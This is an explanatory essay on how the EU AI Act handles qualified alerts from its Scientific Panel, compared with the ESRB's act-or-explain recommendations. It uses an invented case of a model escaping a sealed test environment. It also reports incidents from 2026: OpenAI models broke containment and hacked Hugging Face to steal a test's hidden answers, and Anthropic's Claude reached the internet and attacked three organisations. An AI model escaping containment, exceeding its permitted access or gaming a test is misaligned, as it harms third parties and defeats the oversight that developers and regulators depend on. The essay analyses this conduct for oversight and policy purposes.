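# Expert alerts about AI models: who should have to answer them, and what should follow

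## What is an expert alert, and what can it oblige anyone to do?

An expert alert is a formal warning by independent specialists that a particular AI model may pose a serious risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts, can send the authorities such a warning, which the Act calls a qualified alert. People disagree about who should take such warnings seriously and how much the law should require of them.

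In an invented case, a few independent researchers are testing a model that several million people use, mostly through other companies' products. It drafts letters for a hospital, writes code for a bank and answers customers for an airline. The researchers give the model long programming tasks in a test environment, a sealed set of computers with no internet connection. In three of two hundred runs, they record traffic leaving the environment. The model seems to have found a flaw in the software meant to contain it.

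The researchers cannot be sure they are right. They may have set up the environment badly, they have no access to the developer's internal records, and they do not know whether the version in the hospital would behave the same way. But if they are right, the matter should not wait for a journal article. They can write to the regulator, the company that built the model, or the hospital, the bank and the airline.

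In a similar case in the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and had attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In both episodes the public learned of the breach from the developer. An expert alert is meant for cases where outsiders see signs of a problem that the developer has missed or has not disclosed.

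### Models, systems and systemic risk

The researchers' warning concerns a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The legal definition in *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The model in the invented case is on sale, so the definition covers it. It is less clear whether the definition covers a version that breaks out in the developer's own laboratory and that nobody outside has used. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this research exemption puts the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic outside the Act. But people familiar with the Commission's inquiries think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, according to Stanciuc.

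A hospital cannot do much with a bare model until somebody adds an interface and connects it to the hospital's files. The Act calls the finished product an AI system. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, typically contain a general-purpose model, and the European Commission treats them as systems because they will usually have some form of interface.

The difference between model and system separates developers from deployers. The developer, called a "provider" in the Act, is the company that builds a model and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, like the hospital. Somebody who asks the same model for a recipe at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Often another firm buys access to the model and builds the product that the hospital buys. The hospital may then have no contract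 with the developer, and its staff may not know whose model they are using.

Under the AI Act, systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm must be significant for the Union's market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread along the chain of firms and users who build on the model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Only developers of models with systemic risk carry the Act's substantial risk-management duties, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

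A voluntary code of practice helps developers meet those duties. Developers who follow it must assess four systemic risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model that escapes its test environment may be a case of loss of control, and if it then attacks other people's computers, it may also be a case of cyber offence. In finance, "systemic risk" means a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the economy.

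### What each addressee can do

The addressee of an alert is the person or body that the experts direct it to and that has any duty that follows from it. The three possible addressees of the researchers' letter differ a good deal in what they could do with it.

A regulator can investigate and give orders. For general-purpose models in the EU, that regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their global turnover. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

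However, regulators cannot repair a model, and at first they know little more than the experts have told them. Investigations also take time and people. According to Stan, the unit using the new powers had 36 staff when those powers came into force. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, and on 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. These were the AI Office's first cases, and later ones may go faster, but a process that takes months would not reassure researchers who feared an escape within a week.

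A model's developer can check the researchers' suspicion sooner than anyone else, because it holds the internal records, the earlier test results and the model itself. If the suspicion proves right, the developer can retrain the model, fix the flaw in the test environment or switch off a version that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. However, the developer also has the most to lose by agreeing with the researchers.

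A deployer can stop using the model or limit its use without anyone's permission. The hospital could cut its system off from patient records that same afternoon and still let it draft routine letters. But this protects only the hospital. The bank, the airline and every other customer would each have to make their own decision. A hospital is also not well placed to judge whether three runs out of two hundred should worry it.

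### From being informed to having to act

Whoever receives the alert, the law can attach consequences of very different strength to it. In rising order they are:

1. Being informed. The addressee learns of the matter and owes nothing in return. When the Commission means to use its powers after a qualified alert, for instance, it must first tell the AI Board, which brings together the member states, and *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires no reply from the Board.
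2. Acknowledging receipt. The addressee confirms that the alert has arrived, perhaps with a date, a reference number and the name of the person handling it.
3. Deciding by a deadline. The addressee must make up its mind, as the AI Office must within two weeks of receiving a complete qualified alert under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).
4. Giving reasons. The addressee must also say why it decided as it did; under the same regulation, the AI Office owes the Scientific Panel reasons when it refuses the Panel's request to obtain information from a developer.
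5. Acting or explaining. The addressee must either take a recommended action or justify its inaction, which is the rule for recommendations from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the body that warns of risks to the EU's financial system, as the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) sets out.
6. Acting. The addressee must do what the alert calls for, as a developer would if a law made it suspend a model on the day the researchers' letter arrived.

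A duty to act or explain is stricter than a duty to give reasons. An addressee that only has to give reasons can choose what to address, and "we looked into it and saw no need to go further" may be enough. Under act or explain, the addressee must either do what the experts recommended or justify not doing it, so the alert has to contain a recommendation. The researchers in the invented case would have to write not only "we suspect an escape" but also something like "test this version again, with outside observers, before the end of the month".

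### Bound to answer or bound to obey

A "binding" expert alert may be one that the addressee must answer or one that it must obey. An addressee that only has to answer may reply that it will do nothing. The word "binding" can easily mislead, since the ESRB's recommendations are not legally binding but a recipient still cannot simply ignore them. A duty to respond is a legal duty to answer an alert by a deadline, whatever the answer is. On the scale above, only the last step is a duty to obey.

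Most of the debate is about the duty to answer, and the invented case suggests why. The researchers have only three odd runs and a suspicion. If their letter alone could take the model off the market, they would have a regulator's power without a regulator's access to the developer's records, and the hospital, the bank and the airline could lose the model because of a badly configured test. A duty to answer requires much less certainty from the experts, because their suspicion only has to be good enough to deserve a reply.

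A developer can send an empty reply. It might write back within the week that it takes safety seriously and has found no cause for concern, and go on running the model exactly as before. This is a real weakness, but even a poor reply records a named person's reason and the date they gave it. If the model later breaks into somebody's network, others can compare that reason with what happened. They would have much less to go on if the developer had not replied.

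A duty to obey can still arise after an alert, but the alert doesn't create it. OpenAI and Anthropic at first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, which are formal demands under the Act, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests, the European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, and how they had since changed their safety practices. The companies owed their answers to the Commission. If it ever ordered a change to a model, they would also be obeying the Commission, not the experts who helped write the questions.

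### Two separate choices

"Alerts should be binding" also leaves open whom they would bind. One listener might imagine a regulator that has to open an investigation, and another a company that has to pull its product. They may argue for some time before noticing that they are discussing different proposals. Whom an alert addresses and how strong its consequence is are separate choices, and they can be combined in any way. The grid shows every combination applied to the invented case.

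| | Regulator | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Receives the alert | Receives the alert | Receives the alert |
| Acknowledging receipt | Confirms and names an official | Confirms and names an engineer | Confirms and names a manager |
| Deciding by a deadline | Decides in two weeks whether to investigate | Decides in two weeks whether to retest the model | Decides in two weeks whether to keep using the system |
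| Giving reasons | Says why it will or will not investigate | Says why it will or will not retest | Says why it will or will not carry on |
| Acting or explaining | Investigates as recommended, or justifies not doing so | Retests as recommended, or justifies not doing so | Limits use as recommended, or justifies not doing so |
| Acting | Must investigate | Must withdraw the model | Must switch the system off |

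A regulator's power over companies is separate from its place in this grid. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that urges the Commission to follow up its information requests with a "full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". A regulator could have the power to take all these steps against a developer and still have no duty to the experts, not even to acknowledge their letter.

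Some of the eighteen combinations would be foolish. If every deployer of a popular model had to send written reasons to the researchers, a handful of people would receive thousands of letters, most of them from organisations with nothing to add. A law could also use more than one combination. It could give the regulator two weeks to decide whether to investigate, require the developer to retest the model or explain why not, and let the hospital, the bank and the airline just receive a copy.

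## What happens now when the AI Act's Scientific Panel raises an alert?

The researchers in the invented case could not send a qualified alert, because only the Scientific Panel can. They could use the AI Office's complaint tool, however. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions it alongside a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. They could also try to persuade a panel member to take up their three odd runs. Under Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the European Commission's rules for the panel, members may start work on an alert at any time without a request from the AI Office. That work would be unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

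### From a suspicion to a vote

Article 90 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the panel to raise an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

In the researchers' case, the panel would rely on the concrete-risk ground. It would not have to prove that the model escaped, since a reason for suspicion is enough. But it would have to say what the risk is, and a general fear that models are getting better at hacking would probably not be enough. The risk must also exist at Union level. A fault in one hospital's own set-up would not qualify, but a flaw in a model that several million people use across several countries would seem to.

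The panel could use the Article 51 ground to alert the AI Office to a model before anyone has reported an incident. Even if a model falls below the Act's computing threshold, the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact match those of a model above the threshold. It considers factors such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

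The alert can be short. It must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and name the developer's point of contact. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered. The logs of the three runs and two pages of explanation could be enough.

If the panel wants to see the developer's records before it votes, it can ask the European Commission to demand them. At least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, must support the request, and it must show that the panel could not do the task without the information. Under the Commission's regulation, only a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can make such a request. The Commission appoints rapporteurs, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative may need its cooperation before they can ask for the records.

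Any three members can also ask the chair to arrange a hearing, where the researchers could explain their tests. But the regulation requires the participants' names and the conclusions to be published on a public website, so a hearing would be an awkward place to discuss an unfixed flaw.

To send the alert, the panel needs a simple majority of its members, which is 31 votes now that the Commission has filled all 60 seats. Because the majority is of all members, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this, as they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline usually count as agreeing. The regulation contains no faster route for emergencies.

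Once the panel has its majority, it sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure online interface. It can use the same interface to correct, change or withdraw the alert, for example if the researchers later discover that they misconfigured their test environment.

### Two weeks from a complete alert

Article 90 by itself does not require the Commission to act on an alert. The Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but the article sets no deadline and no duty to reply.

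Article 19 of the European Commission's regulation is stricter. Within two weeks of receiving the complete alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and either decide to launch one or more of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or close the alert. Those measures cover requests for information, evaluations of the model and requests that the developer take action.

The "may" in the Act and the "shall" in the regulation do not conflict, because the AI Office must decide whether to act but can decide not to. The regulation sets no test for that decision, so the AI Office could close an alert because it finds the evidence weak, is already looking into the matter, or has no staff available. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the Commission's resourcing of enforcement, which makes the last reason plausible. The regulation also sets no penalty for missing the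 deadline.

The AI Office may require more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as "complete" until that information arrives. Suppose the panel sends its alert on 1 March. On 14 March the AI Office asks for the logs of all two hundred runs, and the researchers deliver them on 24 March. The two weeks run from 24 March, so the decision is due on 7 April. The AI Office could ask again on 6 April, because the regulation sets no limit on how often it may do so.

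It makes sense to allow such questions, because an office that had to decide within two weeks on whatever the panel first sent would probably close many alerts that deserved a second look. But the rule seems to come from a different procedure. Almost the same sentence appears in the article on requests for the developer's records, and in both places the AI Office questions "the requesting member", although no single member sends an alert. The rule can also delay alerts. If the AI Office asks for something that only the developer has, the panel may have to ask the AI Office to get it, and the AI Office may take two weeks to process that request while the alert remains incomplete.

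If the AI Office decides to go ahead, it must first inform the AI Board, though it does not need the Board's approval. The panel's Secretariat, after consulting the chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two other members to advise the Commission on the measures.

### Closing an alert without reasons

If the AI Office decides not to go ahead after an alert, the regulation does not require it to tell the panel why. This omission is strange, because the regulation does require reasons when the AI Office refuses the panel's request for a developer's records (a "request for assistance").

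| | Request for assistance | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 20 members | 31 members |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| If the AI Office says no | It must notify the panel and give reasons | It must close the alert |
| What the AI Board learns | Regular reports on all requests and decisions | Notice before the AI Office launches a measure |

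If 20 members ask for a document and do not get it, they are entitled to an explanation, but 31 members who warn of a dangerous model are not entitled to one. National market surveillance authorities, which check products in the member states, also get reasons when the AI Office turns down their request for the panel's help. If a complaint by a company that builds on another firm's model has led to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must let the company express its views before closing the proceedings, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

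The AI Office can explain itself voluntarily, and it may well do so because it needs the panel's help. The panel's rules of procedure could also require an explanation, but the panel cannot adopt them alone. It votes on a proposal from its Secretariat and needs the Secretariat's agreement, and the AI Office runs the Secretariat together with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The AI Office would therefore have a say in any duty the rules placed on it. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel nor its report of the panel's November meeting mentions such a rule.

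Outsiders may not learn of an alert at all. Article 12 of the 2025 regulation lists what the Secretariat must publish, including the members' names, their declarations of interest, the rules of procedure and the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but the list does not include alerts. The regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and never calls them opinions. One could still argue that they are opinions, since the duty to publish covers opinions from the tasks that Article 68 gives the panel, and alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks. Even then, the Secretariat could withhold confidential business information and trade secrets, and an alert about a particular model may contain a lot of both. Panel members are not free to publish such details themselves because each has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

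### What the Commission can do to the developer

An alert places no duty on the developer. Neither Article 90 nor the 2025 regulation requires anybody to tell the developer about it, so the developer may first hear of the matter when the Commission writes to it. But the measures the Commission can take afterwards do bind the developer.

The mildest option is a request for information under Article 91. A developer that refuses to answer, or gives misleading answers, can be fined for that alone, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web. The Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

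Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's 2026 regulation lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. The developer must comply by the Commission's deadline. Before the Commission had these powers, the EU had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

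In the invented case, evaluators with access to the model's internal state and the developer's test records could repeat the two hundred tasks and find out whether the model had escaped or the researchers had made a mistake. The Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call, so somebody who voted for the alert might later test the model. The developer may object if it thinks an expert is not independent.

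Under Article 93 the Commission can request measures from the developer, including reducing a risk, restricting access to the model, and withdrawing or recalling it. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings for a fine.

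All this takes time, so the 2026 regulation provides interim measures for urgent cases. Where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. To do this, it needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. An alert may show a risk without showing an infringement, so the panel would help its case by naming the duty that the developer seems to have neglected, such as the duty to assess the risk of losing control of the model.

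Designation works differently because it changes which rules apply to a model. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out. But Article 19 of the 2025 regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert if it launches nothing under Articles 91 to 93, and designation is not among those measures. Read literally, this rule would make the AI Office close an alert about an undesignated model even if it agreed with the panel and the Commission then designated the model without further inquiry.

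Before fining a developer under Article 101, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents cited in those findings, except for confidential passages. It has no right to the panel's internal papers, so it might never see the panel's drafts or learn how the members argued. However, the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove its case.

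The AI Office's powers also depend on when a model came to market. According to PPC Land, its full powers were to apply from August 2026 to newer models, but only from August 2027 to those on the market before August 2025. An alert about an older model could therefore reach the AI Office before it can use its full powers on that model.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of the 60 members work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August, just after the two incidents that would become its first cases. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to a test they were taking, The Next Web reports. The other involved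 intrusions by Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed on 31 July, according to Fortune (2026).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the authorities, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology. They were a general check on the industry, and the Commission did not need an alert to send them.

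The panel became involved on 9 October, when it held a special meeting with Virkkunen. Members discussed the incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those requests also covered whether the incidents had affected the EU, the European Commission reported. According to the Commission spokesperson whom Uuk cites, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

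On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and where it needed their scientific advice, and invited them to suggest topics for later work. Members also discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on the main kinds of systemic risk. Because the panel is still deciding what to work on, it may not yet be ready to send many alerts.

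As of early December 2026, no qualified alert has become public. Neither the European Commission's report of the November meeting nor its page on the panel mentions one. The panel may have sent one in confidence, since the regulation does not clearly require publication. The published record instead describes the panel helping to question two developers without voting on an alert.

That route worked because the AI Office was already interested. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves, the press had covered them widely, and the AI Office wanted help with its questions. An alert would matter most when the panel has noticed something that the AI Office has missed or would prefer to leave alone. Nobody yet knows from experience how the AI Office would handle such an alert.

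### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The same two incidents have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The answer also determines what the panel can send an alert about, because its power to warn of a concrete risk applies to "a general-purpose AI model". If a model in the laboratory does not count as one, the panel has no legal basis for an alert about it.

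The lawyers whose view Constantin reports think the Act does not reach that far, and the research exemption in its definition supports them. So do the rules on the Act's scope. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) publishes, the Act applies to developers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". On this reading, a developer whose unreleased model attacks another company may have broken other laws, such as those on computer crime, but the AI Office has no authority over the test.

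Virkkunen takes a broader view. In the interview carried by Dunya News, she said that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models and that regulators can use it to deal with rogue systems. Her statement was political, but a legal argument can be built around it. A company that sells a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. If it learns in the laboratory that its models can break out, but leaves this out of its risk assessment for the model on sale, it has arguably failed in that duty. The Commission would then not need to show that the escaped version was itself on the market. The people familiar with the Commission's inquiries hold a similar view.

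The broader reading is persuasive where the model in the laboratory closely resembles one on sale, but less so where the two have little in common. It gives the Commission very little basis for acting if a company keeps its most capable model entirely to itself. On the lawyers' reading, the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, which The Next Web describes as a flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that version in the EU when it ran the test, the exemption would not seem to apply to it, wherever the test took place.

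No court has settled the matter. The Commission's requests to the two companies show that it thinks it is at least allowed to ask, and their replies may reveal which versions were involved. Until then, the panel would be wise to write any alert about the model on sale and use what happened in the laboratory as evidence. The researchers in the invented case would not have this problem, because they tested a model that the hospital, the bank and the airline already use.

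## How does a qualified alert differ from an act-or-explain recommendation?

The European Commission can close a qualified alert without explaining why to the Scientific Panel, its own AI experts. But when it receives a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which is made up largely of central bankers, it must act or explain why it hasn't. For example, the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 September 2025* (2025) urged the Commission to treat a certain kind of stablecoin scheme as not permitted under the EU's crypto-asset rules, and asked it to report by 31 December 2025 what it had done or justify doing nothing.

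### Warnings and recommendations

Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually backed by reserves that the issuer holds. The ESRB was worried about schemes in which a company in the EU and a company outside it issue the same token and split the reserves between them. In a panic, holders worldwide might try to cash in their tokens with the EU company, whose share of the reserves might not be enough to pay them all.

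If the ESRB had only described this danger, it would have issued a warning, whereas a recommendation also proposes a remedy. The two have different consequences under the ESRB's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010, as consolidated in November 2025). Article 17 requires the addressee of a recommendation to report its actions to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and to "substantiate any inaction". The article does not require a reply to a warning.

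A qualified alert is more like an ESRB warning than an ESRB recommendation in that the panel need not propose a remedy, and the AI Office is free to ignore any the panel does propose.

A recommendation takes more work to write than a qualified alert. The stablecoin document contains ten recommendations, each with its own reporting date, the last at the end of 2027. If the Commission decided that the schemes were permitted after all, the ESRB recommended that it at least put them under a special framework with safeguards. In its compliance handbook, the ESRB (2016) advises drafters to set clear deadlines and, where necessary, to describe what would count as compliance. The researchers in the invented case could write "we saw unexplained traffic in three runs" in an afternoon, but they would need longer to decide who should retest the model, by when, and what result would settle the matter.

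Article 16(2) of the ESRB's founding law lists only public bodies as addressees: the EU itself, member states, financial supervisors, the European Central Bank (ECB), the authorities that wind up failing banks, and the Commission where EU legislation is concerned. If the ESRB thinks commercial banks are lending recklessly, it has to write to their supervisors rather than to the banks.

### How the ESRB votes and checks the answers

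The General Board makes the ESRB's decisions. Its voting members are the ECB's president and vice-president, the governors of the national central banks, the heads of the three European financial supervisory authorities, a Commission representative and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. With 27 member states, there are 37 votes. A country can send a senior official from another authority instead of its governor if that authority has the leading role in financial stability.

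A warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and so does a decision to publish either one. At least two-thirds of the voting members must normally be present. If the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, adopted the rule for recommendations, it would need 40 votes if everybody voted, but only 27 if 40 members did. The panel's current rule requires 31 votes for an alert, however many members take part.

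After the reporting date, a team of assessors grades the replies. At least two assessors review each reply, and nobody grades their own country or institution. They grade addressees that acted on a scale from "fully compliant" to "non-compliant", and those that did not as either "inaction sufficiently explained" or "inaction insufficiently explained". A sufficient explanation earns the same score as full compliance. Addressees with poor provisional grades can explain themselves further before the General Board approves the results.

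If the ESRB finds an explanation inadequate, it tells the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and any European supervisory authority concerned. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding. The process ends there because, according to its handbook, the ESRB has no formal enforcement powers and relies on peer pressure and disclosure.

In 2019 the ESRB recommended that the European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three European supervisory authorities, issue guidelines on the information that national authorities should share about branches of foreign banks. The EBA issued none and chose to explain instead. It said that authorities rarely needed to share such information for this purpose, that nobody had reported any obstacles and that existing law worked well enough. In an assessment the ESRB published in January 2026, its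 assessors agreed with the EBA, graded its inaction "sufficiently explained" and gave it an overall grade of "fully compliant".

The Commission may yet make a similar argument about stablecoins. Its statements to the press in October 2025 suggested that it did not share the ESRB's main concerns, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Howcroft reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the existing rules were a "robust and proportionate framework" for the risks. Such statements do not satisfy Article 17, which requires the Commission to give its reasons to the ESRB, and the ESRB can find them inadequate.

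### The two instruments compared

| | Qualified alert | ESRB recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts | General Board, mostly central bank governors |
| Addressee | AI Office | Public bodies, including supervisors, member states and the Commission |
| Subject | A particular general-purpose AI model | A risk to the financial system |
| Voting rule | Majority of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast |
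| Remedy proposed? | Optional | Always |
| Deadline | Two weeks from a complete alert | Set in each recommendation, often a year or more |
| Reasons for inaction | Not required | Required |
| Judge of the answer | Nobody | The ESRB |
| Publicity | No clear duty to publish | General Board decides case by case |
| Powers behind it | The Commission can investigate, restrict and fine | None of the ESRB's own |

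The deadlines are not quite comparable, because the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, while an ESRB addressee must usually have finished something, such as a draft law or a set of guidelines, by the reporting date.

The ESRB's General Board can also keep a recommendation confidential, but the addressee must still answer to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. A law could therefore require an addressee to give reasons without requiring that they be published.

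### Why the rules differ

Differences in power explain part of the contrast. The ESRB cannot order a bank to do anything, so it must persuade the authorities that can, and their duty to explain gives it some leverage. The panel writes to a body that can itself investigate a developer and have it fined. The AI Act's drafters may have thought this body needed good evidence from the experts more than it needed pressure.

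This explains less than it seems to, because many of the ESRB's addressees are supervisors with strong powers of their own, and they still have to act or explain why they haven't. The panel has no more authority over a developer than the ESRB has over a bank, and both write to others who can act but may not want to.

The people who issue recommendations and those who issue alerts also differ in standing. Recommendations come from central bank governors and the heads of supervisory authorities, who are peers of the officials they write to. A governor may vote for a recommendation that his own institution then has to answer, so grading one another's replies comes naturally to them. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, its members serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time, and the Commission decides whether to reappoint them. If they graded the AI Office's answers,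 they would be judging part of the Commission, which appoints them.

The ESRB has a group much like the panel, its Advisory Scientific Committee, which includes 15 outside experts. They advise the General Board but cannot issue recommendations themselves, and only the committee's chair and two vice-chairs can vote on the board, with three of its 37 votes. The AI Act lets scientists send an alert on their own authority, which may be why less follows from an alert than from an ESRB recommendation.

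The subject matter also differs. ESRB recommendations mostly concern policy, which an authority can usually explain without revealing anything about a particular bank. An alert is about one company's model, so a full public explanation of why the AI Office closed the alert could disclose trade secrets or an unfixed flaw. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but it hardly explains why the AI Office doesn't have to give its reasons to the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality.

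### The invented case under both procedures

Suppose the researchers persuade the panel to take up their three odd runs, but the AI Office decides to do nothing. The developer has informally assured the Office that a faulty monitoring tool produced the traffic, and the Office believes this without asking for the tool's records.

In the table below, the dates for the qualified alert come from the earlier example, set in 2027. The other column covers a hypothetical case in which the panel could use the ESRB's procedure, with the AI Office as addressee. The panel would then have to recommend something, such as repeating the two hundred tasks with outside observers. The AI Office gets 97 days to reply, as the Commission did for its first report on stablecoins. The assessment takes about seven months, the time between the EBA's final reporting date and the publication of its grade.

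| Date | Qualified alert | Act or explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Panel sends the alert | Panel sends the recommendation, with copies to the Parliament and the Council |
| 14 March | AI Office asks for the logs of all the runs | |
| 24 March | Researchers deliver the logs, so the alert is complete | |
| 7 April | AI Office closes the alert | |
| 6 June | | AI Office replies that it will not retest the model, and why |
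| January 2028 | | Panel finds the explanation insufficient and tells the AI Office, the Parliament and the Council |

After the qualified alert, the panel would know by 7 April that the AI Office was not going to act, but it might never learn that the decision was based on the developer's word. The AI Board would probably hear nothing. The researchers would depend on what the panel's members were free to tell them, and the public might not know there had been an alert.

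Under act or explain, the panel would wait two months longer for an answer but would get one it could use. It could ask whether anybody had looked at the monitoring tool's records. If nobody had, it could find the explanation insufficient, and the Parliament and the Council would know that the AI Office had relied on an unchecked assurance. The public would learn this only if the panel had voted to publish the recommendation, in which case the AI Office could publish its own account too.

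In either version, nobody retests the model. In January 2028 the hospital, the bank and the airline may still be using it, and the panel's only further step is to complain to the Parliament and the Council.

### Is act or explain the stronger device?

An act-or-explain recommendation puts more pressure on the addressee than a qualified alert does, because the addressee must justify inaction to somebody who can reject the justification. But the ESRB's record is a reason to be cautious about how much this pressure achieves.

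Answers do not always arrive on time. When the assessors of the 2019 recommendation began work, eight of its 33 addressees had not reported, and the team had to follow up with them. One was the Commission, whose report was originally due at the end of 2022, a deadline the ESRB later moved to June 2025. The Commission received the top grade because it had reviewed the law and started several changes to it.

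The grades are also hard to interpret. All 33 addressees ended with a good grade, but some had received poor provisional grades. The assessors asked those addressees for more information and then raised all of their grades. The first replies may just have been incomplete, since many of the forms had gaps, or officials may be reluctant to fail their colleagues. The published results fit both explanations, and they do not establish whether the recommendation changed what anybody did.

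The AI Act would lack some of what makes the ESRB's procedure work. The ESRB's assessors could compare the accounts of 31 national and European authorities. When one authority reported sending information and the other did not mention receiving it, the assessors asked about the mismatch. They could also check the EBA's claim that such exchanges were rare, since they had found only two cases themselves. The panel would deal with a single AI Office and have no second regulator's account to compare with the Office's. If the AI Office replied that it had cleared the model based on the developer's records, the panel could not check this without seeing the records, and under the present rules the AI Office decides whether the panel may see them.

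Peer pressure would also be weaker, because the AI Office would be the only body in its table. A supervisor with the only red mark in a table of 31 has to explain that mark in its own country.

A qualified alert can affect a company much sooner than an ESRB recommendation, because a formal request for information could reach the developer within weeks. One of the ESRB's stablecoin recommendations asks supervisors to make EU issuers prove that their banks can sell assets and move money quickly in a crisis. Supervisors have until the end of 2026, fifteen months after the ESRB adopted the recommendation, to report on what they have done. If they decline to act, the ESRB cannot make the demand of issuers itself.

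A qualified alert gives the AI Office a deadline for deciding what to do, but it is not the source of the Office's power to make demands on a developer, as the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. If the Office is willing to act, the deadline may be all the panel needs, and a long exchange of recommendations and replies would only slow things down. If the Office is unwilling, its powers don't help the panel, but a duty to explain would at least make it give its reasons.

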